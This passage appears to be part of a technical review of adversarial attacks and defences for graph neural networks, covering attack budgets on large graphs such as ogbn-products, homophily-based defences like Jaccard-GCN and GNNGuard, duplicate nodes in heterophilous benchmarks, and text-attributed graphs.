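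The evidence for the defence against global attacks on ogbn-products is weaker. Geisler and colleagues designed the changes against an undefended GCN and applied them to the defended model. On Cora ML they could also attack a version of the defence directly, and its accuracy with a 10% budget was 69.0%, compared with 75.2% under the transferred attack. The direct attack has to invert an $n \times n$ matrix, so it cannot run on ogbn-products. They also had to shrink the defended network to fit it into memory, and it beat most of the alternatives only when the budget was above 1%. The best temperature rose with the size of the dataset, so on large graphs the defence worked best when it was closer to an ordinary mean.

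### What can run in 2026

Many attacks still cannot handle ogbn-arxiv, which has about one-fourteenth as many nodes as ogbn-products. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo and colleagues tested seven attacks on single nodes and gave each experiment at most 120 hours. On ogbn-arxiv, experiments finished for only three attacks and two undefended models, GCN and GraphSAGE, and on only one split. The three attacks were PR-BCD; SGA, which considers only a small subgraph around the target; and L1D-RND, a deliberately simple baseline that changes edges almost at random. Two other attacks needed more than 100 GB of memory and failed on 44 GB GPUs.

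Nettack fit into memory but was too slow. A single change took about 0.4 seconds per target node on Cora, 8 seconds on PubMed and 21 minutes on ogbn-arxiv. Ogbn-arxiv has 63 times as many nodes as Cora, but the attack took about 3,400 times as long. Making one change for each of 50 targets would take over 17 hours. Testing all five budgets, from one change to five, would take more than 200 hours if the time grew with the budget as it did on PubMed. Some of the 120 hours also went on tuning. Ngo and colleagues tried 2,187 combinations of settings for the GCN alone, so a study with less tuning could have included more models.

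The results on ogbn-arxiv disagree with earlier ones about whether SGA or PR-BCD is the stronger attack. With one change per target, SGA made the GCN misclassify 37% of the targets, compared with 23% for PR-BCD and 16% for L1D-RND, a nearly random baseline. With five changes, the figures were 59%, 39% and 37%. Against GraphSAGE, PR-BCD with five changes did worse than L1D-RND, at 28% compared with 35%. But when Geisler and colleagues compared the two attacks on a GCN for the same graph, PR-BCD beat SGA by 92% to 58%.

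Geisler and colleagues used PR-BCD to attack the GCN under test, whereas Ngo and colleagues used it to attack a separately trained stand-in. Geisler's study also allowed a number of changes equal to a quarter of the target's edge count, which is far more than one for a well-connected paper. So the ranking of two attacks on the same dataset can depend on what the attacker knows and how many changes are allowed.

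Recent defence papers use different attacks to work around the same limits. *Kernel-Complexity Edge Sanitization for Training-Free Defense against Structural Graph Attacks* (2026) uses PR-BCD on ogbn-arxiv because Metattack, the meta-gradient attack of Zügner and Günnemann, is infeasible there. Its defence keeps 58.6% accuracy at a 10% budget, but ProGNN, an older defence used for comparison on PubMed, runs out of memory. *RGDM* (2026) also rules out Metattack and Nettack at this size and uses an improved version of DICE, which deletes random edges within classes and adds random edges between them. Its defence gains 2.25 percentage points over a GCN at a 10% budget.

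DICE is probably an easy test. On Cora ML, Geisler and colleagues found that the original DICE with a 10% budget lowered a GCN's accuracy only from 82.7% to 80.9%, while PR-BCD lowered it to 64.5%. The improved version of DICE may be stronger, but a defence that withstands random changes may still fail against deliberately chosen ones.

*Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) reports only attacks transferred from other models on ogbn-arxiv, because an attack aimed directly at its defence must store data for every candidate edge, which takes too much memory on that graph. The paper suggests that this memory requirement could count as an advantage. It would be one against an attacker with the same hardware and method, but it also means that nobody has measured the defence's worst-case performance on ogbn-arxiv.

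Attacks on the full ogbn-products graph still seem to be rare, and some studies that list the dataset use a small sample of it. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) uses a sample of 12,011 products and 21,987 edges so that poisoning attacks can run efficiently. *GRAPHTEXTACK* (2025), which tests an attack that inserts new nodes, uses 54,025 products and 74,420 edges. The mean degree is 3.7 in the first sample and 2.8 in the second, compared with 50.5 in the full graph and 3.9 in Cora. Both samples keep the 47 product categories but lose almost all the links around a typical product, so results on them are poor evidence of how products with many links withstand an attack.

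### Equal percentages are unequal budgets

If a graph has $m$ edges and $n$ nodes, and the attacker may change a share $e$ of the edges, then the budget per node is

$$\frac{\Delta}{n} = \frac{e\,m}{n}.$$

The same percentage therefore allows the attacker more changes per node in a graph with more edges per node. The table applies the formula to a budget of 2%. The last column gives the percentage that allows one change for every ten nodes.

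| Dataset | Edges per node | Changes at 2% | Changes per node at 2% | Share for 0.1 changes per node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 1.95 | 106 | 0.04 | 5.1% |
| Cora ML | 2.84 | 160 | 0.06 | 3.5% |
| PubMed | 2.25 | 886 | 0.04 | 4.4% |
| ogbn-arxiv | 6.84 | 23,156 | 0.14 | 1.5% |
| ogbn-products | 25.26 | 1,237,183 | 0.51 | 0.4% |

The attack that lowered the GCN to the level of an MLP on ogbn-products thus had about one change for every two nodes. Because each edge has two ends, an attacker with that many changes could alter one link at every product in the graph. On Cora, a 2% budget is enough to alter one link at about one paper in 13. To match the changes per node on ogbn-products, an attacker on Cora would need a budget of 26%, which most authors would consider very large.

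Akhondzadeh and colleagues call it unrealistic to use the same percentage budgets on ogbn-arxiv as on Cora ML, and they also tested budgets of 0.1%, 0.5% and 1%. In another experiment, they let the attacker control only 1,000 nodes and picked 1,500 others as targets, by analogy with someone who buys 1,000 accounts on a social network. This may be closer to a real attack, since the number of accounts someone can buy does not grow just because the network does.

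Papers also differ in which edges they count when they set the budget as a percentage. Akhondzadeh and colleagues count only edges that touch a node under attack. If the attacked nodes are a random 10% of the graph, about 19% of the edges touch at least one of them, so a 5% budget is only about 1% of all edges. A budget of 5% of all edges would allow about five times as many changes for the same attacked nodes.

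### Fragile graphs and resistant nodes

Geisler and colleagues concluded that GNNs on large graphs are not robust, and found them extremely fragile to attacks on single nodes. Ngo and colleagues found that nodes with many edges are hard to attack. Nodes in the large graphs have more edges on average, so the two findings seem to conflict, but most of the conflict disappears when the attackers' budgets are expressed in the same units.

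One measure of robustness to global attacks is the number of changes per newly misclassified test node. On Cora ML, a 10% budget lowered the GCN's accuracy by 18 points, or about 1.7 changes per misclassified node, and a 25% budget lowered it by 35 points, or about 2.3. On ogbn-products, if the GCN started from the 75.6% that Hu and colleagues report, a 2% budget lowered its accuracy by about 16 points, or 3.6 changes per misclassified node. The comparison is reasonably fair because the ogbn-products budget, about 0.5 changes per node, lies between the two on Cora ML (0.28 and 0.71), although the graphs also differ in their classes and features. By this measure ogbn-products was harder to attack than Cora ML, and it looked more fragile because 2% of its edges is such a large number.

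The attacker can also use the budget where it does the most damage. Products with thousands of links would raise the total number of edges, and with it the budget, but the attacker can use the extra changes on products with only a few links. Even on Cora ML, Geisler and colleagues found that a single change was enough to flip each of the GCN's 22.9% least confident predictions. A model can therefore lose a lot of accuracy even when many nodes in the graph are resistant.

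The unit used for the budget matters in the same way for attacks on single nodes. Geisler and colleagues set this budget as a share of the target's degree. With a budget of a quarter of the degree, PR-BCD flipped the predictions for 38% of its targets on Cora ML and 92% on ogbn-arxiv. But that budget allows one change for a paper with four links and 25 for a paper with 100.

In the toy model from the first section, a node whose $d$ neighbours all agree with it flips after $d + 2$ insertions. The number of insertions grows with the degree, but as a share of the degree it falls:

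$$\frac{d+2}{d} = 1 + \frac{2}{d}.$$

An attacker must insert 3 edges to flip the prediction for a node with one edge, or 300% of its degree, and 52 edges for a node with 50, or 104%. The second node is much harder to flip when the budget is a number of edges and much easier when it is a percentage of degree, although the classifier is the same.

The weights in a real GCN may make well-connected nodes even easier to attack in percentage terms. A neighbour $j$ of node $i$ has the weight $1/\sqrt{(d_i+1)(d_j+1)}$, so neighbours with few edges count for more. Suppose the target's genuine neighbours have 50 edges each, and the attacker links the target to a node that had one edge and now has two. The new neighbour then counts $\sqrt{51/3} \approx 4.1$ times as much as a genuine one. If the genuine neighbours have only four edges each, as is typical in Cora, it counts $\sqrt{5/3} \approx 1.3$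 times as much. In a dense graph, an attacker who picks poorly connected nodes can therefore outweigh many genuine links with a few false ones. Neighbours in ogbn-arxiv also agree less often than those in Cora ML (a homophily of 0.65 compared with 0.78), so the attacker has less agreement to overcome.

Ngo and colleagues instead gave every target the same budget of one to five changes. On Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, the average misclassification rate of high-degree nodes was between 5% and 28%, even though the models had no defence. They also found that three strong attacks on Cora succeeded against 88% of nodes with one edge, 61% of those with five and 18% of those with 15. The decline was uneven, with 29% at nine edges and 47% at twelve, where the results also varied a great deal. *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (2026) reports that, on a dataset of Amazon products, an attack guided by a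 language model also succeeded markedly more often against products with few links.

Five link changes can replace everything the graph records about the neighbours of a paper with one citation, which makes it less clear that the paper should keep its label. A product with 50 links keeps at least 45 of them after the same number of changes. A fixed budget therefore tests low-degree nodes much more severely than high-degree ones, while a budget set as a share of the degree has roughly the opposite bias. Reporting the attack's success rate for each degree and each number of changes would avoid the need to choose between the two.

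### Which nodes are attacked

Most studies of single-node attacks follow the Nettack study in targeting 40 correctly classified nodes: the 10 classified with the highest confidence, the 10 with the lowest, and 20 chosen at random. Degree is not a criterion, and most papers in a citation graph have few links, so the 20 random nodes include few or no well-connected ones.

Ngo and colleagues attacked 50 target nodes: the 10 with the highest degree, the 10 with the lowest, the 10 most certain, the 10 least certain and 10 chosen at random. The attacks' success rates were on average 9.8 percentage points lower than with a selection that left out degree. The drop was about 7 points on Cora and 15 on PubMed. The largest drop was 26 points, for PR-BCD against a GCN on PubMed with three changes.

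They conclude that earlier studies systematically overstated both the strength of attacks and the fragility of GNNs. That is convincing for well-connected nodes, which the usual selection mostly misses, but the new average isn't necessarily closer to the truth for the whole graph. The new selection over-represents the 10 best-connected papers, which make up 20% of its targets but less than 0.4% of Cora. A larger random sample would estimate how vulnerable a typical node is, and separate results for each range of degrees would show which nodes are at risk.

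Small samples also leave a large margin of error. If an attack succeeds half the time, its measured success rate has a standard error of about 8 points with 40 random targets and 7 points with 50. For a group of 10 well-connected nodes with a true success rate of 15%, the standard error is 11 points. Repeating the experiment on new splits helps less than testing entirely new targets would, because the few best-connected papers in the graph are likely to be among the targets each time.

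Ngo and colleagues used one split of ogbn-arxiv and 50 targets per run, so each target node accounts for two percentage points. With five changes per target against the GCN, PR-BCD beat the nearly random baseline by 2.7 points, or little more than one node.

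## Homophily and defences that remove dissimilar links

Homophily affects which of an attacker's link changes do damage. In Cora, PubMed and ogbn-products, about four links in five join nodes of the same class. A link between two very different nodes is therefore suspicious, and some of the best-known defences delete such links or give them less weight. In a graph where neighbours normally differ, these defences can delete useful links.

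### Why attackers join different classes

In the toy model, a link to a −1 node lowers the score of a +1 node, and a link to another +1 node raises it. An attacker on a homophilous graph therefore gains by adding links between classes or deleting links within them. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2021) tested whether real attacks follow this pattern in *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* They used Nettack to change one link per target on Cora, PubMed and CiteSeer. All 424 effective changes reduced homophily, and 423 were insertions.

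A defender knows too few labels to look for links between classes directly, but every node has features to compare, and papers on different topics tend to share fewer words. *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack on a paper with three links. Nettack deleted the paper's link to a fairly similar one and added links to two that shared no words with it.

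Wu and colleagues also tried a GCN that could adjust the weight of each link during training. After an attack by Nettack, an ordinary GCN misclassified the target with 99.8% confidence, while the adjustable version classified it correctly with 91.2% confidence. Training had given low weights to most of the links between papers with no words in common. Wu and colleagues concluded that a defender could delete these links without learning the weights first.

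### Jaccard-GCN and GNNGuard

The resulting defence, which later authors call Jaccard-GCN, measures how far the words of two linked papers overlap. If $W_u$ is the set of vocabulary words in paper $u$, the Jaccard similarity is

$$J_{uv} = \frac{|W_u \cap W_v|}{|W_u \cup W_v|}.$$

The defence computes this similarity for every link, deletes the links below a threshold, and trains an ordinary GCN on what remains. Wu and colleagues deleted only links with a similarity of zero. They call their dataset Cora ML, but its size of 2,708 papers identifies it as Cora. Deleting these links hardly changed clean accuracy (80.7%, compared with 80.9% without the defence). Under Nettack, it raised accuracy on 40 target papers from 2.5% to 60%.

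Jaccard similarity needs binary features, so it does not suit PubMed's word weights. *GANI* (2022), which proposes an attack that inserts new nodes, uses cosine similarity instead when testing the defence on PubMed.

Cosine similarity is also the basis of GNNGuard, which Zhang and Zitnik (2020), in *GNNGuard*, designed as an addition to existing GNNs. Jaccard-GCN filters the graph once before training, whereas GNNGuard compares the current representations $h_u$ and $h_v$ of two linked nodes in every layer:

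$$s_{uv} = \frac{h_u \cdot h_v}{\lVert h_u\rVert\,\lVert h_v\rVert}.$$

It then turns the similarities into weights. If $N_u$ is the number of neighbours of $u$ with non-zero similarity, the node itself gets the weight $1/(N_u+1)$, and its neighbours share the rest in proportion to their similarity:

$$\alpha_{uv} = \frac{s_{uv}}{\sum_{w} s_{uw}} \cdot \frac{N_u}{N_u+1}.$$

The sum runs over the neighbours of $u$. The weights $\alpha_{uv}$ and $\alpha_{vu}$ can differ because each node divides by its own total. A small learned function takes both as input, and GNNGuard deletes the link if the output is below a threshold. GNNGuard then averages each remaining link's weight with its weight from the previous layer, so that the graph does not change too abruptly between layers.

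On Cora, Zhang and Zitnik let Nettack make as many changes as the target node had links. A GCN then classified 25.0% of the targets correctly, compared with 52.5% for Jaccard-GCN and 70.5% for a GCN with GNNGuard. Against the global attack Metattack, GNNGuard helped mainly when the attacker changed many edges. It raised accuracy from 77.1% to 77.6% with 5% of the edges changed, and from 53.1% to 72.9% with 25% changed.

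To illustrate both defences, suppose every paper has four vocabulary words. In the homophilous neighbourhood, the target has two genuine neighbours, A and B, and the attacker adds a link to F, a paper on another topic. In the heterophilous neighbourhood, the genuine neighbours, G and H, are on other topics, and the attacker adds a link to K, which resembles the target. The GNNGuard weights are the values before any links are deleted.

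| Neighbourhood | Neighbour | Words shared with target | Jaccard similarity | Cosine similarity | GNNGuard weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homophilous | A (genuine) | 3 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Homophilous | B (genuine) | 2 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Homophilous | F (inserted) | 1 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Heterophilous | G (genuine) | 1 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Heterophilous | H (genuine) | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
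| Heterophilous | K (inserted) | 3 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

With a threshold of 0.2, Jaccard-GCN removes only the false link from the homophilous neighbourhood. In the heterophilous one, it removes both genuine links and keeps the false one, while GNNGuard gives K three times the weight of G and gives H no weight. Even without an attacker, Jaccard-GCN would remove both genuine links, and GNNGuard would give H no weight.

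Neither defence is safe on a homophilous graph if the attacker knows about it. Mujkanovic and colleagues point out that an attacker can restrict the search to links that the filter keeps. With the threshold of zero that Wu and colleagues used, Jaccard-GCN would keep the link to F because F shares one word with the target.

Zhang and Zitnik claim that GNNGuard can defend heterophilous graphs, but they changed the similarity measure to show it. They built synthetic graphs of 1,000 nodes, with house-shaped groups of nodes attached to a cycle, and labelled each node by its structural role. The nodes had no features, so GNNGuard compared vectors that describe the small patterns of links around each node. Under Nettack, GNNGuard raised a GCN's accuracy from 38.5% to 71.5%. The method can therefore work on a heterophilous graph if the defender knows which kind of similarity to expect between neighbours.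 A suitable measure was easy to choose in this experiment because the labels were structural roles.

### A theory of attacks and heterophily

Zhu and colleagues proved the conditions under which a single change to the graph can harm a simplified two-layer GNN. This GNN has no nonlinear function between layers, and each node takes an unweighted average over itself and its neighbours. They assume that a node's features are a class signal plus a constant background. They also assume that a share $h$ of every node's neighbours belongs to its own class, with the rest spread evenly over the other classes, and that all nodes near the target have the same degree. The attacker alters the graph after training.

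Under these assumptions, a change to a homophilous graph can increase the attacker's loss only if it increases heterophily. The attacker must therefore add a link to another class or remove one within the class. Some changes that increase heterophily do no harm. Changes to the target's own links do more damage than changes further away.

On a heterophilous graph, the result depends on degree. Let $C$ be the number of classes, $d$ the target's degree, and $d_a$ the degree of the node at the other end of the changed link. The attacker benefits from *reducing* heterophily, for example by linking the target to a node of its own class, when

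$$h < \frac{d_a(d-C+2)-(d+2)(C-1)}{(d+1)\,C\,d_a}.$$

In a two-layer model, a neighbour also passes on the features of its own neighbours. In a strongly heterophilous graph, a well-connected node has neighbours mostly from other classes, so a link to it brings in mostly features from those classes, even if the two linked nodes share a label.

This reversal requires high degrees and very low homophily. With five classes, the bound on $h$ is 0.12 if both nodes have 20 links and 0.04 if both have 10. If the target has three links or fewer, the bound is negative, so the reversal cannot happen.

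Zhu and colleagues also ran Nettack on two less homophilous graphs. FB100, a Facebook network with two classes, has a homophily of 0.53, about what random links would give. Snap, a sample of a patent citation network with five classes, has a homophily of 0.13. By the true labels, only 50% of the effective changes on FB100 and 65% on Snap joined different classes, but every change linked the target to a node that the GCN had placed in a different class. Almost all of these nodes had only one or two links, so Nettack rarely chose the well-connected nodes for which the theory predicts a reversal.

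### Keeping a node's own features separate

The features of a node do not depend on its links, so an attacker who changes links cannot alter them. In an ordinary GCN, however, each new neighbour reduces the share that the node's own features have in the result. Zhu and colleagues compared this with a layer that gives the node a fixed share $\alpha$:

$$f(A,X;\alpha) = \left((1-\alpha)\,\bar{A} + \alpha I\right)XW,$$

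where $\bar{A}$ averages over the neighbours alone. They proved that if $h > 1/C$ and $\alpha > 1/(1+d_a)$, a harmful change increases the attacker's loss by less than it would in the ordinary layer.

In the toy model, a +1 node with two +1 neighbours has a one-third share in its own average, and four inserted links flip it. If its share is held at one third as links are added, flipping it takes seven. With a share of one half, no number of insertions can flip it. However, a larger share also means the layer uses less of the information in the links, and at $\alpha = 1$ it ignores them and the model becomes an MLP.

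Several existing GNNs process a node separately from its neighbours, as GraphSAGE does by learning different weights for the two. Zhu and colleagues tested such models against Nettack in the poisoning setting, allowing it as many changes per target as the target had links. They averaged the results over three sets of 60 randomly chosen targets. The table gives the percentage of targets classified correctly after the attack, with clean accuracy in brackets. "SVD" (singular value decomposition) marks defences that first replace the adjacency matrix with an approximation that keeps only its strongest broad patterns.

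| Model | Cora | PubMed | FB100 | Snap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 18.3 (82.8) | 5.6 (85.0) | 0.0 (56.1) | 2.2 (30.6) |
| GraphSAGE | 36.7 (82.2) | 33.3 (84.4) | 33.9 (60.0) | 16.7 (24.4) |
| GCN with GNNGuard | 58.3 (77.2) | 73.9 (82.8) | 0.6 (67.2) | 9.4 (28.3) |
| GraphSAGE with SVD | 71.7 (77.2) | 81.1 (84.4) | 60.0 (60.0) | 26.7 (27.2) |
| MLP | 64.4 | 86.1 | 57.8 | 30.0 |

Separating the node's own features helped on all four graphs. GNNGuard did much better than GraphSAGE on the two citation graphs and much worse on the other two, so a comparison on Cora and PubMed alone would have given the opposite ranking to the other two graphs. The kind of attack also matters. When Metattack changed 20% of the edges of FB100, GNNGuard kept 60.9% accuracy, above the GCN (52.6%) and the MLP (56.6%).

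The MLP is a hard baseline to beat. On PubMed, the best defended GNN only matched the MLP's 86.1%, and on Snap, no GNN reached the MLP's score under Nettack. GraphSAGE with SVD beat the MLP by 7 points on Cora, but the attack was not designed against that combination. When Mujkanovic and colleagues designed attacks for a GCN with SVD, they reduced its accuracy on Cora ML to as little as 9%.

A certificate guarantees that no alteration up to a certain size can change a prediction, so the evidence it provides does not depend on a particular attack. Zhu and colleagues computed probabilistic certificates by classifying many randomly altered copies of the graph and taking a vote. On Cora, the correct predictions of APPNP, which mixes a node's initial prediction back in at every step, withstood 1.86 added links on average, compared with 0.06 for a GCN. APPNP was somewhat less accurate in this test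 (72.0% compared with 74.4%), and 1.86 links is still a small number. Both models could withstand more deletions than additions, which is consistent with Nettack's tendency to insert links.

### Squirrel and Chameleon under attack

*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* includes a larger comparison on two heterophilous datasets, Squirrel and Chameleon. Their nodes are Wikipedia articles, their edges are links between them, and the task is to sort the articles into five levels of monthly traffic. Homophily is 0.24 on Squirrel and 0.28 on Chameleon, according to *Is Heterophily A Real Nightmare For Graph Neural Networks* (2021).

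Ngo and colleagues averaged the misclassification rates of seven attacks on four undefended models. With one changed link, the average was 33.96% on the two heterophilous graphs and 27.78% on the citation graphs Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed. With five, the citation graphs had the higher average, at 52.21% compared with 46.86%. The four additional changes raised the average by about 24 points on the citation graphs and 13 points on the heterophilous graphs.

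The ranking of the attacks changed even more. The average ranks below are out of seven, where 1 is the strongest attack. FGA, the fast gradient attack, changes the links with the largest gradients, and L1D-RND is the nearly random baseline.

| Attack | Average rank, homophilous graphs | Average rank, heterophilous graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 1.64 | 5.48 |
| FGA | 3.10 | 1.92 |
| L1D-RND | 6.27 | 2.33 |

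Nettack made a GCN misclassify only 1.9% of targeted nodes on Squirrel with a single change, while PR-BCD reached 69.9%. On Cora, the two attacks had similar success rates, at 29.6% and 32.1%. Someone who tested a model on Squirrel with Nettack alone would conclude that it was almost invulnerable.

Low homophily alone does not explain Nettack's failure. Snap is more heterophilous than Squirrel, yet Nettack lowered the GCN's accuracy on Snap from 30.6% to 2.2%. Squirrel has about 42 edges per node and Chameleon 16, compared with two in Cora, so the graphs differ in density as well as homophily. High density might explain why the later changes added so little, since five links are a small share of a typical Squirrel article's total. The first change may have had a large effect because GCNs are not very accurate on these graphs, and many of their correct predictions may be close to the decision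 boundary.

The results also varied widely between runs, which an average rank does not show. On Squirrel, with one change, L1D-RND had an average misclassification rate of 24.9% against the GCN and a standard deviation of 33.1 points.

With defences in place, the average misclassification rate on the heterophilous graphs rose from 16.1% with one change to 23.3% with five. On the homophilous graphs, it rose from 20.1% to 40.8%. Ngo and colleagues suggest that heterophilous graphs are more resistant because their neighbourhoods are less uniform to begin with, although at least one of the low rates has a simpler explanation.

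### Zero errors on an empty graph

GNNGuard had a misclassification rate of 0.00 on Chameleon under every attack because it deleted every edge in the graph. This left the attacker with no edges to change, and the model classified each article using only that article's own features, as an MLP does.

The zero also depends on how the benchmark selects its targets. Ngo and colleagues attack only nodes that the model classified correctly beforehand, and count how many it then gets wrong. A model that ignores links makes the same predictions before and after an evasion attack, so it scores zero however inaccurate it is, even if it puts every article in the same traffic category.

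A useful defence must keep some of the links' benefit while limiting the damage from false ones. Researchers can check this by comparing its accuracy over all test nodes, before and after the attack, with an MLP's. If GNNGuard deletes every edge, its accuracy should be close to the MLP's in both cases. The MLP in *Is Heterophily A Real Nightmare For Graph Neural Networks* scored 46.7% on Chameleon. Ngo and colleagues describe GNNGuard as fragile under heterophily, even though its score on Chameleon is the highest possible.

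### Duplicates and better heterophilous datasets

An obvious remedy is to test every defence on heterophilous graphs as well, but two of these graphs, Squirrel and Chameleon, have serious defects. In *A critical look at the evaluation of GNNs under heterophily*, Platonov, Diskin and colleagues (2023) found that many of their nodes represent articles with exactly the same monthly traffic and neighbours as other articles. In Squirrel, for example, 48 nodes all have a traffic figure of 370,193 and the same 15 neighbours. Such duplicates make up 2,978 of Squirrel's 5,201 nodes and 1,387 of Chameleon's 2,277.

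In Chameleon and Squirrel, copies of the same article appear in both the training and test sets, so a model can find the right answer by matching a test node's neighbours to those of a training node. GraphSAGE correctly classified 74.9% of the duplicates in Chameleon, compared with 46.2% of the other nodes. When Platonov and colleagues removed the duplicates, the accuracy of FSGNN, a model with separately computed neighbourhood features, fell from 77.9% to 40.6% on Chameleon and from 68.9% to 35.9% on Squirrel. Its rank fell from first on both graphs to fourth on Chameleon and tenth on Squirrel. A GCN lost 9 percentage points on Chameleon and none on Squirrel.

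Ngo and colleagues report the same node counts as the original versions, so their heterophily results include the duplicates. An attack on these graphs may partly measure how easily a changed link disrupts the matching of duplicates. Platonov and colleagues did not test attacks, so the size of this effect is unknown. Filtering also leaves little accuracy for an attacker to remove. On the filtered Chameleon, the best GNN scored 41.9% (standard deviation 2.7 points) and a network that ignores links scored 36.7% (standard deviation 4.7 points).

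The original versions remain in use. *Efficient Dynamic Algorithms for Graph Neural Networks with Non-Linear Propagation* (2026) describes the duplicates but uses the original splits for its main results because they are standard, and gives results on the filtered graphs separately. Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin, which are also old heterophilous datasets, are no better. They have between 183 and 251 nodes each, and one class in Texas has a single member.

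Platonov and colleagues proposed five replacements. They chose them by adjusted homophily, which corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

$$h_{\text{adj}} = \frac{h - \sum_k D_k^2/(2|E|)^2}{1 - \sum_k D_k^2/(2|E|)^2},$$

where $D_k$ is the total degree of the nodes in class $k$. The result is 1 if all edges stay within classes and about 0 if edges ignore the labels. If degree does not vary much between classes, Cora's value is about 0.77 and PubMed's is at most 0.70.

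The table gives accuracy for the first two datasets and the area under the ROC curve for the others. This area is the probability, in percent, that the model ranks a random positive node above a random negative one, so random guessing would score about 50. The "No links" column gives results for a network that uses only node features.

| Dataset | Nodes | Mean degree | Homophily | Adjusted homophily | No links | GCN | GraphSAGE |
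|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| roman-empire | 22,662 | 2.9 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 65.9 | 73.7 | 85.7 |
| amazon-ratings | 24,492 | 7.6 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 45.9 | 48.7 | 53.6 |
| minesweeper | 10,000 | 7.9 | 0.68 | 0.01 | 50.9 | 89.8 | 93.5 |
| tolokers | 11,758 | 88.3 | 0.59 | 0.09 | 73.0 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| questions | 48,921 | 6.3 | 0.84 | 0.02 | 70.3 | 76.1 | 76.4 |

The questions dataset has a higher plain homophily than Cora only because 97% of its nodes belong to one class. Amazon-ratings and ogbn-products are both networks of Amazon products bought together, but the labels in amazon-ratings are average customer ratings instead of product categories. People often buy similar products together, but these products may have different ratings, so the same kind of link can be homophilous for one set of labels and nearly uninformative for another.

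The replacement datasets were designed to compare accuracy, and not all of them suit tests of attacks. Minesweeper, based on the computer game, is a regular grid, so a false link between distant cells would be easy to spot. In roman-empire, the nodes are the words of a Wikipedia article, and the links follow from word order and grammar. Tolokers is more realistic. Its nodes are workers on a crowdsourcing platform, its links join workers who did the same task, and the goal is to predict who was banned.

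Graph size could also be an obstacle. The full-matrix attack that takes about 20 GB on PubMed would need about 26 GB on roman-empire and over 120 GB on the questions dataset.

### Evidence from synthetic graphs

Real datasets differ in many ways at once, so researchers also generate graphs in which they can vary one property at a time. *Is Homophily a Necessity for Graph Neural Networks?* (2021) added links between classes to Cora, CiteSeer, Squirrel and Chameleon in a fixed pattern that favoured certain pairs of classes. The GCN's accuracy first fell and then rose, approaching 100% as the new pattern came to dominate. Links between classes can help a GCN if they follow a regular pattern, and a similarity filter could remove those links. On a homophilous graph, however, the first few links between classes reduce accuracy because they conflict with the existing pattern.

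Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, varied the share of links between communities from 0% to 10%. They report that a GCN was generally most robust at 6% and least robust at 0%, and recommend training on more varied graphs. The evidence for this is weak. When Metattack changed 10% of the links, accuracy was 70.5% with no links between communities, 64.1% with 4%, 77.1% with 6% and 63.2% with 8%. At 6%, the GCN was also much more accurate after four changes by Nettack (93.2%) than after two (61.2%), which is hard to explain by graph structure. All of the graphs were strongly clustered, so the results provide little evidence about heterophily.

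The simulations in *Complex Network Effects on the Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks* cover a wider range, with four kinds of random graph that each have 1,200 nodes, two classes and about ten links per node. Some graphs have hubs with very many links, while in others the nodes have nearly equal degrees. The simulations also vary homophily and how well the features predict the class. In each case, Nettack changes the links of the target's neighbours, and robustness is measured as the number of changes needed for a given success rate.

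The defence changed only which nodes had labels for training. One version labelled the nodes with the most links, and another, GreedyCover, tried to give every unlabelled node some labelled neighbours. With high homophily and no features, both made the GCN harder to attack on all four kinds of graph. The benefit shrank as homophily fell and as the features became more informative. When homophily was low and the features were highly informative, both versions still helped somewhat on graphs whose nodes had nearly equal degrees, but made the GCN easier to attack on graphs with hubs.

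## Features, text and language models

The defences in the previous section compare the features of linked nodes, so they work only as well as those features describe the nodes. The standard features of Cora, PubMed and ogbn-products keep little of the original text. Researchers have therefore turned the datasets into text-attributed graphs, whose nodes carry their original titles, abstracts or product descriptions. On these graphs, an attacker can change a paper's text as well as its links. Researchers can also test GraphLLMs, which are classifiers that give a large language model a node's text and information about its neighbours.

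### What a word vector leaves out

Each row in Cora's feature matrix shows which of 1,433 word stems occur in a paper. It omits word order, word counts, and any word too rare for the vocabulary. Nobody can rebuild the abstract from it, so methods that need the original text can't work from these features.

The vector also gives an attacker unrealistic freedom. Any combination of indicators corresponds to some list of words, but often not to a paragraph that could pass as an abstract. The problem is worse in ogbn-products, where each of the 100 features is a weighted combination of many word counts. Word counts are whole numbers, so most small changes to these features match no possible product description. No Amazon seller could make such a change, though it can still show how sensitive a model is to its input.

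WTGIA, an attack from 2024, picks damaging word indicators for new nodes and then has a language model write text around those words. *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* reports that the attack becomes less effective as the text becomes easier to understand.

### Where the text came from

In 2023, Xiaoxin He and colleagues collected titles and abstracts for the papers in Cora and PubMed to use in TAPE, a method that passes a language model's explanations of each paper to a GNN. Text for ogbn-products was still available from the product data behind the graph, but they used a sample of 54,025 products. *GRAPHTEXTACK* later used a sample of the same size. The text version of CiteSeer has only 3,186 papers, compared with about 3,300 in the usual version.

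*Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* seems to use only a sample of ogbn-products, as several other robustness studies do. It reports results for one of the older attacks on ogbn-products but not on ogbn-arxiv. That would be odd if it used the full ogbn-products graph, which has 14 times as many nodes as ogbn-arxiv. A GCN also scores 86.5% on the paper's version of ogbn-products before any attack, far above the 75.6% that Hu and colleagues obtained on the full graph.

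### Attacks on links and on text

Lei, Yi and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison, in *Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning*. They used ten graphs: four citation networks (Cora, CiteSeer, PubMed and ogbn-arxiv), the Wikipedia network WikiCS, two social networks (Instagram and Reddit), and three networks of Amazon products (History, Photo and Computer), but not ogbn-products.

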